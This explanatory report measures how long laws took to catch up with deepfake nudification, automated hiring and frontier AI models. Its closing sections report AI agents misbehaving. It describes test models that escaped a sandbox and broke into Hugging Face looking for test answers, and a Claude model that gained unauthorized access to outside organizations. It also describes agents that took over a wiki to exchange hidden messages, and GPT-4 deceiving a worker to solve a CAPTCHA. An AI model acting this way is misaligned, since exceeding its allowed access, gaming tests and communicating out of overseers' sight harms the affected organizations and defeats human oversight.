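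Minnesota outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes in 2023, but that law did not help the people depicted if the maker kept the images private. A 2026 law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $500,000. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and all but one member of the House supported it. Governor Tim Walz signed it in May, and it took effect on August 1.

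xAI sued on July 27. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a record of the case, shows that the company asked for an emergency order two days later and that the court refused. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank also declined to suspend the law while the case continued. On October 2 a federal appeals court halted enforcement until it decides xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota had an enforceable ban for 62 days.

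xAI argues that the law restricts protected speech. It also maintains that its image generator has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people, and it has begun suing users who, it alleges, got around them. The technology writer Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, thinks that Minnesota drafted the law badly in its rush to act. He compares it with the state's earlier law against sharing private sexual images, which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld in late 2020. That court accepted the earlier law because it was narrow. It applied only to people who intentionally shared a private image without consent, and it had seven exemptions, for purposes such as journalism, medical treatment and research. Masnick regards the new law as far too broad by that standard.

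The state's position also has considerable merit. In his September ruling, quoted in MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), Frank described the harm as undisputed and noted that the legislature had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously". He called the constitutional questions complex but did not decide them. He held that xAI had waited too long to sue and would suffer no irreparable harm. The state also argues that it needed the law because Grok was generating a "staggering" amount of sexual material involving children. Masnick answers that such material was already illegal and that a law limited to it might have survived.

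No court has yet ruled on whether the ban is constitutional. The appeals court's order pausing the ban was a single sentence with no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually consider an appeal's chances before they grant such an order, so the pause is a weak sign that the state will lose.

The case is poor evidence that laws made quickly are less durable. Minnesota's legislators were already considering a nudification bill in early 2025, well before the Grok episode, so they had more than a year to work on it. California's election laws also took months to pass. Virginia acted faster than either by adding fake images to an existing narrow law, and its amendment has lasted. A law's breadth and subject seem to matter more than the time spent on it. American courts give political speech and satire especially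 strong protection, while a person's interest in keeping their body private is a stronger reason for a restriction.

Speed could still do indirect damage if it leads legislators to skip the exemptions, and Masnick may be right that this happened in Minnesota. The careful route has a drawback too, which is delay. Minnesota passed its law on private sexual images in 2016, and prosecutors waited more than four years for the state's highest court to confirm that it was valid. A law can also have some effect before a court suspends it. For example, xAI told the court it would switch off features for users in Minnesota because it feared the fines.

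The end date in a list of lags should therefore cover court rulings as well as agency decisions. Otherwise, Minnesota would appear to have closed a gap that was open again in December 2026.

### The intervals

The table gives the lag for each kind of rule, measured to the enforcement date unless noted otherwise. "In force" means the rule already applied when the Grok episode began. The rows on marking and elections use only the first starting date, because DeepNude and Grok's undressing feature had little to do with those harms.

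| Harm and jurisdiction | End of the interval | From the Reddit videos (December 11, 2017) | From DeepNude (June 26, 2019) | From Grok (January 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing sexual deepfakes, Virginia | July 1, 2019 | 1.6 years | 5 days | In force |
| Sharing, California (civil suits) | January 1, 2020 | 2.1 years | 0.5 years | In force |
| Making or sharing, South Korea | June 25, 2020 | 2.5 years | 1.0 years | In force |
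| Possessing or watching, South Korea | October 16, 2024 | 6.8 years | 5.3 years | In force |
| Sharing, England and Wales | January 31, 2024 | 6.1 years | 4.6 years | In force |
| Making, England and Wales | February 6, 2026 | 8.2 years | 6.6 years | 36 days |
| Publishing, US | May 19, 2025 | 7.4 years | 5.9 years | In force |
| Publishing, US | First conviction and first site seizure, by June 13, 2026 | At most 8.5 years | At most 7.0 years | At most 163 days |
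| Failing to remove images, US | May 19, 2026 | 8.4 years | 6.9 years | 138 days |
| Failing to remove images, US | First FTC penalty on a platform, none known by December 5, 2026 | Over 8.9 years, unfinished | Over 7.4 years, unfinished | At least 338 days, unfinished |
| Supplying face-editing tools without a consent prompt, China | January 10, 2023 | 5.1 years | 3.5 years | In force |
| Supplying nudify tools, Minnesota | August 1, 2026 (halted October 2) | 8.6 years | 7.1 years | 212 days |
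| Supplying nudify tools, EU | December 2, 2026 | 9.0 years | 7.4 years | 335 days |
| Unmarked deepfake audio and video, China | January 1, 2020 | 2.1 years | – | – |
| Unmarked AI content, EU, new systems | August 2, 2026 | 8.6 years | – | – |
| Unmarked AI content, EU, older systems | December 2, 2026 | 9.0 years | – | – |
| Election deepfakes, Texas (video only) | September 1, 2019 | 1.7 years | – | – |
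| Election deepfakes, California | January 1, 2020 | 2.1 years | – | – |

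## Automated hiring

Since the 1960s, US law has forbidden employers to reject applicants for their race, sex or age. But an applicant who receives an automated rejection rarely learns what caused it. Many of the new rules on hiring software therefore make employers tell applicants about the software, test it for bias or publish the test results. New York City's version took effect in 2023, and there is little sign that the city has enforced it.

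### When automated hiring began

By the early 1990s, employers were storing résumés in databases and searching them for keywords. In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had begun using a program closer to today's tools to decide which applicants to interview. It imitated past staff decisions, and it marked down women and people whose names did not look European. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program may have denied interviews to as many as 60 people a year. Measuring from that program would add about three decades to every lag below, but the school was choosing students rather than employees, and the doctor who wrote the program had set its criteria himself.

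The recent rules mainly concern software that derives its criteria from data about past applicants or employees. A reasonable capability date for such software is September 2012, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Xerox was letting software choose its call-center workers. The software had found that experience in the job mattered little. Some retail chains had already been scoring applicants' questionnaires for years, so an earlier date is possible, but the Xerox report is a prominent public account of a large company relying on such software.

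The best spread date is June 2017, when the same newspaper described how Unilever, the consumer goods company, was hiring graduates. Applicants played short games and recorded answers to interview questions, and software scored both. Programs that score video interviews may assess an applicant's words and tone of voice, and at the time some also assessed facial movements. Unilever had bought its tools from vendors, so other large employers could do the same, but many did not. A later survey by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, found that nearly one in four organizations used automation or AI in HR work, according to Workforce Bulletin. A researcher who defines spread as use by most employers would need a later date.

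The harm date is the hardest to choose. The best-known option is October 10, 2018, when Reuters reported on a tool that Amazon had begun building in 2014. The tool gave applicants one to five stars and had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon had noticed the bias by 2015 and later disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate applicants, although Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The report documented a defect that had gone unreported for at least three years, but it identified nobody who missed out on a job.

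The first documented harm came in spring 2020. iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, used software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The intervals below use April 1, 2020 as the harm date. This date is open to question because the software applied a simple age limit rather than a score learned from data. A strict researcher could leave the harm date blank for learned scores, because no court has yet found that such a score kept anyone from getting a job.

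### The first state law

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act before that injury. The governor signed it in August 2019, and it took effect on January 1, 2020. An employer that wants AI to analyze a recorded interview must tell the applicant beforehand, explain how the AI works and obtain consent. The National Law Review groups the act with a Maryland law that also requires disclosure and consent but covers only facial recognition. Maryland's law took effect in October 2020.

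The Illinois Act has an application date but arguably no enforcement date, because it specifies no penalty and names no authority to enforce it. Consent is also weak protection for someone who needs the job, since the Act does not require the employer to offer another kind of interview.

### Local Law 144

New York City went further by requiring employers to test their tools. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify applicants who live in the city. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each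 day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial or ethnic group and each sex, and for combinations of them:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In the city's example, an employer selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent), which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that justifies a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under this law an employer could keep using a tool that scored 0.4, provided it published the figure. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

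People use the phrase "in force" loosely, and this law took effect about six months before the city began enforcing it. AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* dates the proposal to February 27, 2020, about a month before the harm date. The City Council passed the law on November 10, 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned on December 13. AGORA gives December 11 as the enactment date, while *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), gives only the month. The law took effect on January 1, 2023, 100 days after DCWP published its first draft of the rules. DCWP held a hearing on that draft, issued a second on December 23, and held another hearing in January. Hogan Lovells' *United States of America* reports that DCWP postponed enforcement to April 15. CIO Dive reported that DCWP then postponed it to July 5, announcing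 the new date along with the final rules.

Passage took 653 days, the statute's grace period lasted 386 days, and enforcement began 185 days after that. During those 185 days, employers had a legal duty that the department had said it would not enforce.

The final rules also changed the law's scope. Under them, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that this leaves companies to decide whether the law covers them. Two employers with identical software can have different duties if one says it gives the score slightly less weight than the interview.

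### Looking for the audits

Cornell University researchers tested the law from a job seeker's position in *Null Compliance* (2024). Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

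Those numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, and the study uses its title as the name for this problem. An employer may have posted no audit because it does not use such software, believes its software falls outside the definition, is still looking for an auditor, or chose to keep a completed audit private. The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had not used them for jobs in New York.

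As a rough check based on the SHRM survey, if a quarter of the 267 employers had used covered tools, about 67 should have posted audits, almost five times the number the students found. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall because the survey counted every kind of automation in HR, while the city's definition is narrow. The sample also leaned toward professional employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Still, the gap is so wide that differences in definition and missed web pages may not explain all of it.

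The published results also look selective. Of 386 impact ratios in the posted reports, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* gives a plausible motive. The theoretical maximum penalty for withholding an audit is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case, and the city offered employers no protection against that.

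### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes it. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. If so, the department was mostly checking companies that had already tried to comply and learned little about those that had posted nothing.

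The department otherwise waited for complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that it received only two in two years. One reason is that applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Another is that the city's 311 hotline misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls on the subject, or nine of the 12 calls the article reports. That is a small sample, but with so few real complaints, even one misdirected call matters.

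Sources disagree about how much more the department could have done. *Null Compliance* maintains that the law doesn't let the department start investigations on its own, whereas the Comptroller faulted the department for being passive. The department has since accepted most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still referred to "quiet enforcement activity" in August 2026, and the department does not appear to have penalized any employer by early December. Local Law 144 has been enforceable for 3.4 years without a known enforcement action.

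### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Later state rules rely more on discrimination law. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the result is discriminatory, whatever the employer intended. It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Employers must tell workers when they use AI this way, but the legislature left the timing and content of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. The department published draft rules, scheduled a hearing and then postponed the whole process, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. As in New York, the requirement took effect before the rules explaining how to meet it, but the ban on discriminatory results doesn't depend on such rules.

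California's process was shorter because its Civil Rights Council could use the authority it already had over employment discrimination, without a new law from the legislature. The council's regulations, in effect since October 1, 2025, specify how the state's existing employment discrimination law applies to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

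Connecticut's law will apply from October 1, 2027. It requires notices that name the tool and describe the data it uses, but not bias audits. But courts may consider an employer's own testing when they hear a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test. New York's law undermined that incentive by making the results public.

### Colorado's disappearing law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that Polis expressed reservations when he signed it and that attempts to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session. The Act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in an August 2025 special session, legislators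 postponed it to June 30, 2026.

On May 14, 2026, 47 days before the new deadline, Polis signed a replacement. The 2024 Act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler attributes the change in part to heavy criticism from industry and a legal challenge in federal court. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

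The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It retains disclosure and record-keeping duties, and the state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. CFO Dive reports that an employer whose tool materially influenced a rejection must describe the tool's role within 30 days. That description would give applicants a factual basis for a complaint, which applicants in New York have mostly lacked.

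Colorado enacted its law in May 2024, but that date should not count as the end of the gap because no employer has had to comply with the law. The postponements add up to 11 months, but that figure is also misleading because the state changed the rule as well as the date. Colorado's interval should end in January 2027 if the harm is that applicants get no explanation. If the harm is that employers need not take care to prevent a tool from discriminating, the interval has no scheduled end, because the state dropped the 2024 Act's requirement and has not scheduled a replacement.

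### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also classes hiring software as high-risk. Providers will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible, and employers will have to inform applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending law that contains the ban on nudification tools postponed them to December 2, 2027.

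The European Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, the duties for hiring systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. The Parliament and the national governments both rejected this and chose fixed dates, which makes the lag easier to predict.

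Talks on the amendment failed on April 29, 2026, and succeeded on May 7 after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Parliament adopted its position on June 16 (Council of the European Union, 2026), and final adoption came on June 29, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27, six days before the duties would have begun. It took 247 days from proposal to publication, while the AI Act had taken more than three years. EU legislators can evidently work much faster when duties are about to take effect for companies that say they aren't ready.

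The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. The standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and countries were late in setting up the bodies that would supervise companies and assess their systems. The preamble concludes that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Cooley adds that industry and national governments had raised concerns about the timetable.

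The argument about standards is only partly convincing. The Act itself states the duties, and following a standard only earns a company a presumption that it complies. A careful company could have prepared without a standard, though at greater cost and with less certainty. The lack of national authorities is a stronger reason for delay, since unsupervised duties would have repeated New York's experience across the EU. But the governments that voted for the delay had themselves failed to set up those authorities.

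In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. For job applicants, the most serious objection may be to an exemption for older systems. If a vendor lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The postponement therefore gave vendors 16 more months to bring exempt products to market. Vendors update hiring software often, so the exemption's effect depends on what counts as a significant change.

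Testing a tool for racial bias usually requires data on applicants' race, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The amendment helps here by letting employers as well as developers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

European applicants had some protection in the meantime. Since 2018 the EU's general data protection law has restricted solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruitment as an example. A 1995 directive already contained a similar right. Both leave a large gap, because an employer can often avoid the restriction by having a person genuinely review the software's recommendation. The AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2, 2025, with fines possible from that August. The Commission reads the ban as covering job interviews,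 so one kind of video scoring has been subject to an enforceable EU rule for more than a year.

### Discrimination law in court

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup in May 2022. The company agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, and a court approved the settlement in September 2023, about 3.4 years after the harm date. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing. *Null Compliance* describes it as the first case of algorithmic hiring bias but an atypical one, because the software screened out every older applicant. The harder cases involve disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages one group. For example, a tool might prefer recent graduates without recording anyone's age.

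*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test case on automated hiring. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and received only rejections. Workday sells the software but does not employ the people who use it to hire, so the case also tests whether a vendor is liable.

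In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join his age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations, whereas that weight is decisive under New York's law. About three weeks before her ruling, President Trump had ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, which leaves private plaintiffs to bring most such cases.

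Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). An appeal on this point after a judgment could still undo the age claim.

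In June, Lin had also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the claims may cover people who applied for jobs in other states.

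The plaintiffs asked for class action status in September, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the existing group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. In filings summarized by Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that each employer makes its own decisions. It also says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

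That comparison reveals little about whether the two groups' rejection rates differ, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, and both groups would have similar stories either way. Workday has a better point about the evidence on age. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the company handed over does not record it. A New York bias audit would not have provided evidence on age either.

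Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Under the method used for cloned voices, the entry for age limits programmed into software should be September 2023, with a note that the defendant settled. Under the same method, the entry for disparate impact from learned scores should be "untested".

### The intervals

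Each lag in the table ends at the date in the second column. Rows marked "scheduled" are unfinished cases, and their lags will change if the date changes again.

| Rule or case | End of the interval | From Xerox (September 2012, capability) | From Unilever (June 2017, spread) | From iTutorGroup (April 2020, harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview law applies (no stated penalty) | January 1, 2020 | 7.3 years | 2.5 years | −3 months |
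| New York City law enacted | December 11, 2021 | 9.2 years | 4.5 years | 1.7 years |
| New York City law takes effect | January 1, 2023 | 10.3 years | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| New York City enforcement begins | July 5, 2023 | 10.8 years | 6.0 years | 3.3 years |
| First penalty under the New York City law | None known by December 5, 2026 | Over 14.2 years, unfinished | Over 9.4 years, unfinished | Over 6.6 years, unfinished |
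| EU ban on inferring emotions, fines possible | August 2, 2025 | 12.9 years | 8.1 years | 5.3 years |
| California civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | 13.0 years | 8.3 years | 5.5 years |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 1, 2026 | 13.3 years | 8.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Colorado replacement law | January 1, 2027 (scheduled) | 14.3 years | 9.5 years | 6.8 years |
| Connecticut notice law | October 1, 2027 (scheduled) | 15.0 years | 10.3 years | 7.5 years |
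| EU high-risk duties for hiring systems | December 2, 2027 (scheduled) | 15.2 years | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| General US law, programmed age limit (iTutorGroup settlement) | September 2023 | 11.0 years | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |
| General US law, disparate impact of learned scores | Untested on December 5, 2026 | Over 14.2 years, unfinished | Over 9.4 years, unfinished | Over 6.6 years, unfinished |

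## Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike deepfake and hiring rules, which deal with a particular use of AI, frontier rules mostly bind the company that trains the model, before all its uses are known. China had rules for such models in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The EU could not fine a developer until 3.7 years after the release, and it had fined none by early December 2026.

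### GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4

The American company OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on May 28, 2020. Earlier language models usually needed extra training for each new task. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after reading an instruction and a few examples, so the paper's publication is a sensible capability date for general-purpose models. Few people could try GPT-3 at first, because outside developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021.

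The spread date is easier to choose because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and people in most countries could use it for free in a browser.

For people who worry more about severe dangers than everyday misuse, GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023, is a suitable date to start measuring the delay. Before the release, outside testers found that the model could not acquire resources and copy itself, but in one test it got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. Eight days after the release, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models.

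ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released 104 days apart, so for most laws the delay is about the same measured from either one. Measuring from GPT-3 adds two and a half years.

All three dates may be too early for the gravest dangers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published a few months after GPT-4, said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dates dangerous cyberattack capabilities to 2026. On that view, the rules the EU adopted in 2024 came about two years before the capabilities.

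### Why there is no single harm date

A deepfake tool does one kind of damage, so its harm can be dated from the first victim. Harm from a general-purpose model is harder to date because the model can go into thousands of products, each of which may harm people in its own way. In June 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. That harm is documented, but it would make no sense as the start date for a rule on biological weapons.

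Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and that developers may not detect them. A model's abilities can also change after release, as people find new ways to use it. The release date therefore does not show when a particular danger began.

The EU requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, the manipulation of people, and humans losing control of AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). One set of duties covers all four risks, but each has a different harm date, and people would dispute every one. For loss of control, the best candidates are the incidents of 2026 described below. There is no harm date yet for a model that helps someone kill large numbers of people.

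### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, less than a year after GPT-3, but the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so a program for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model with no particular purpose didn't fit any category.

National governments began working on this gap in late 2021. On December 6, 2022, they agreed on a position that would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, but they had drafted the text months before its release. The European Parliament's position of June 14, 2023 went further, with specific duties for what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct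 instead of binding duties on these models, and the dispute threatened the whole Act until negotiators reached a deal in December.

The deal created two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents.

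The EU adopted the Act on June 13, 2024, and it entered into force on August 1, according to the European Commission. The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models took 365 days to pass, counting from Parliament's text of June 2023. Counting from the Commission's proposal gives 1,149 days, but that proposal contained nothing on these models, so it is a doubtful starting point. After passage, companies had 415 days before the duties applied, and another 365 passed before anyone could enforce them. For frontier models, the wait after passage was therefore more than twice as long as the legislative work on that part of the Act. A government that wanted a shorter lag could have saved more time by cutting the grace period than by shortening the debate.

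### A year of duties without penalties

In the year before August 2026, the Commission held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice", and the Commission expected to continue them after gaining its new powers. Most of the relevant providers, which the Commission supervises through its AI Office, had also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

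The dialogues had mixed results. In March 2026 an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the summary of training data that the Act already required, but that some smaller providers had been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is one official's account, but it fits what happened later, when the Commission sent some of its first formal requests to companies that had not published the summary.

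Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, including GPT-4, have an even longer grace period, until August 2, 2027. Companies replace their models quickly, so many of these older models will probably be retired before the duties apply.

From August 2, 2026, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Unlike the ban on nudification tools, these rules don't depend on national authorities.

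### When the first requests went out

Reports differ on when the Commission first used these powers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests for information went out on September 1, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as August 24.

Mätzler's date of August 24 is almost certainly right. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he was well placed to see the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday, August 26, also supports him. It cites Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which began on Monday, August 24. September 1 seems to be the day the Commission publicly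 confirmed the requests, at its midday press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The French financial site Boursorama reported the news that afternoon.

September 1 would lengthen the interval between the enforcement date and the first use of the powers from 22 days to 30.

The requests required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain how they protect a model from theft, by people or by an AI, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider got a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

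None of this counts as a first action. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect another, and risks a fine if it ignores that too, but Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is enough for a fine. On either account, the Commission had so far only asked questions and had not ordered any company to change anything.

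### Agents that reached outside systems

The Commission gained its powers during a series of incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. The agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

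Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Then, in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki. They had exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity, not OpenAI or the AI Office.

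OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission, which confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets firmer deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident may have had no deadline under the code, since nobody has shown that anything was stolen or damaged. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog.

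By mid-October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarizes a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

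No penalty has followed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies but could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

A case would be hard to win. The Act exempts research, and its duties on systemic risk begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model that it had never released. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. The breach also happened in July, when OpenAI's duties applied but the Commission's powers did not. The courts would also have to decide whether the Commission can now fine a company for something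 it did before those powers took effect.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach 17 days before the EU AI Act's enforcement date of August 2, 2026. The EU's lag from this harm looks very short because legislators had already set that date in the text they adopted two years earlier. The breach did not bring it forward. If the research exemption turns out to cover the breach, the Act has no enforceable rule for this harm and the lag has not ended.

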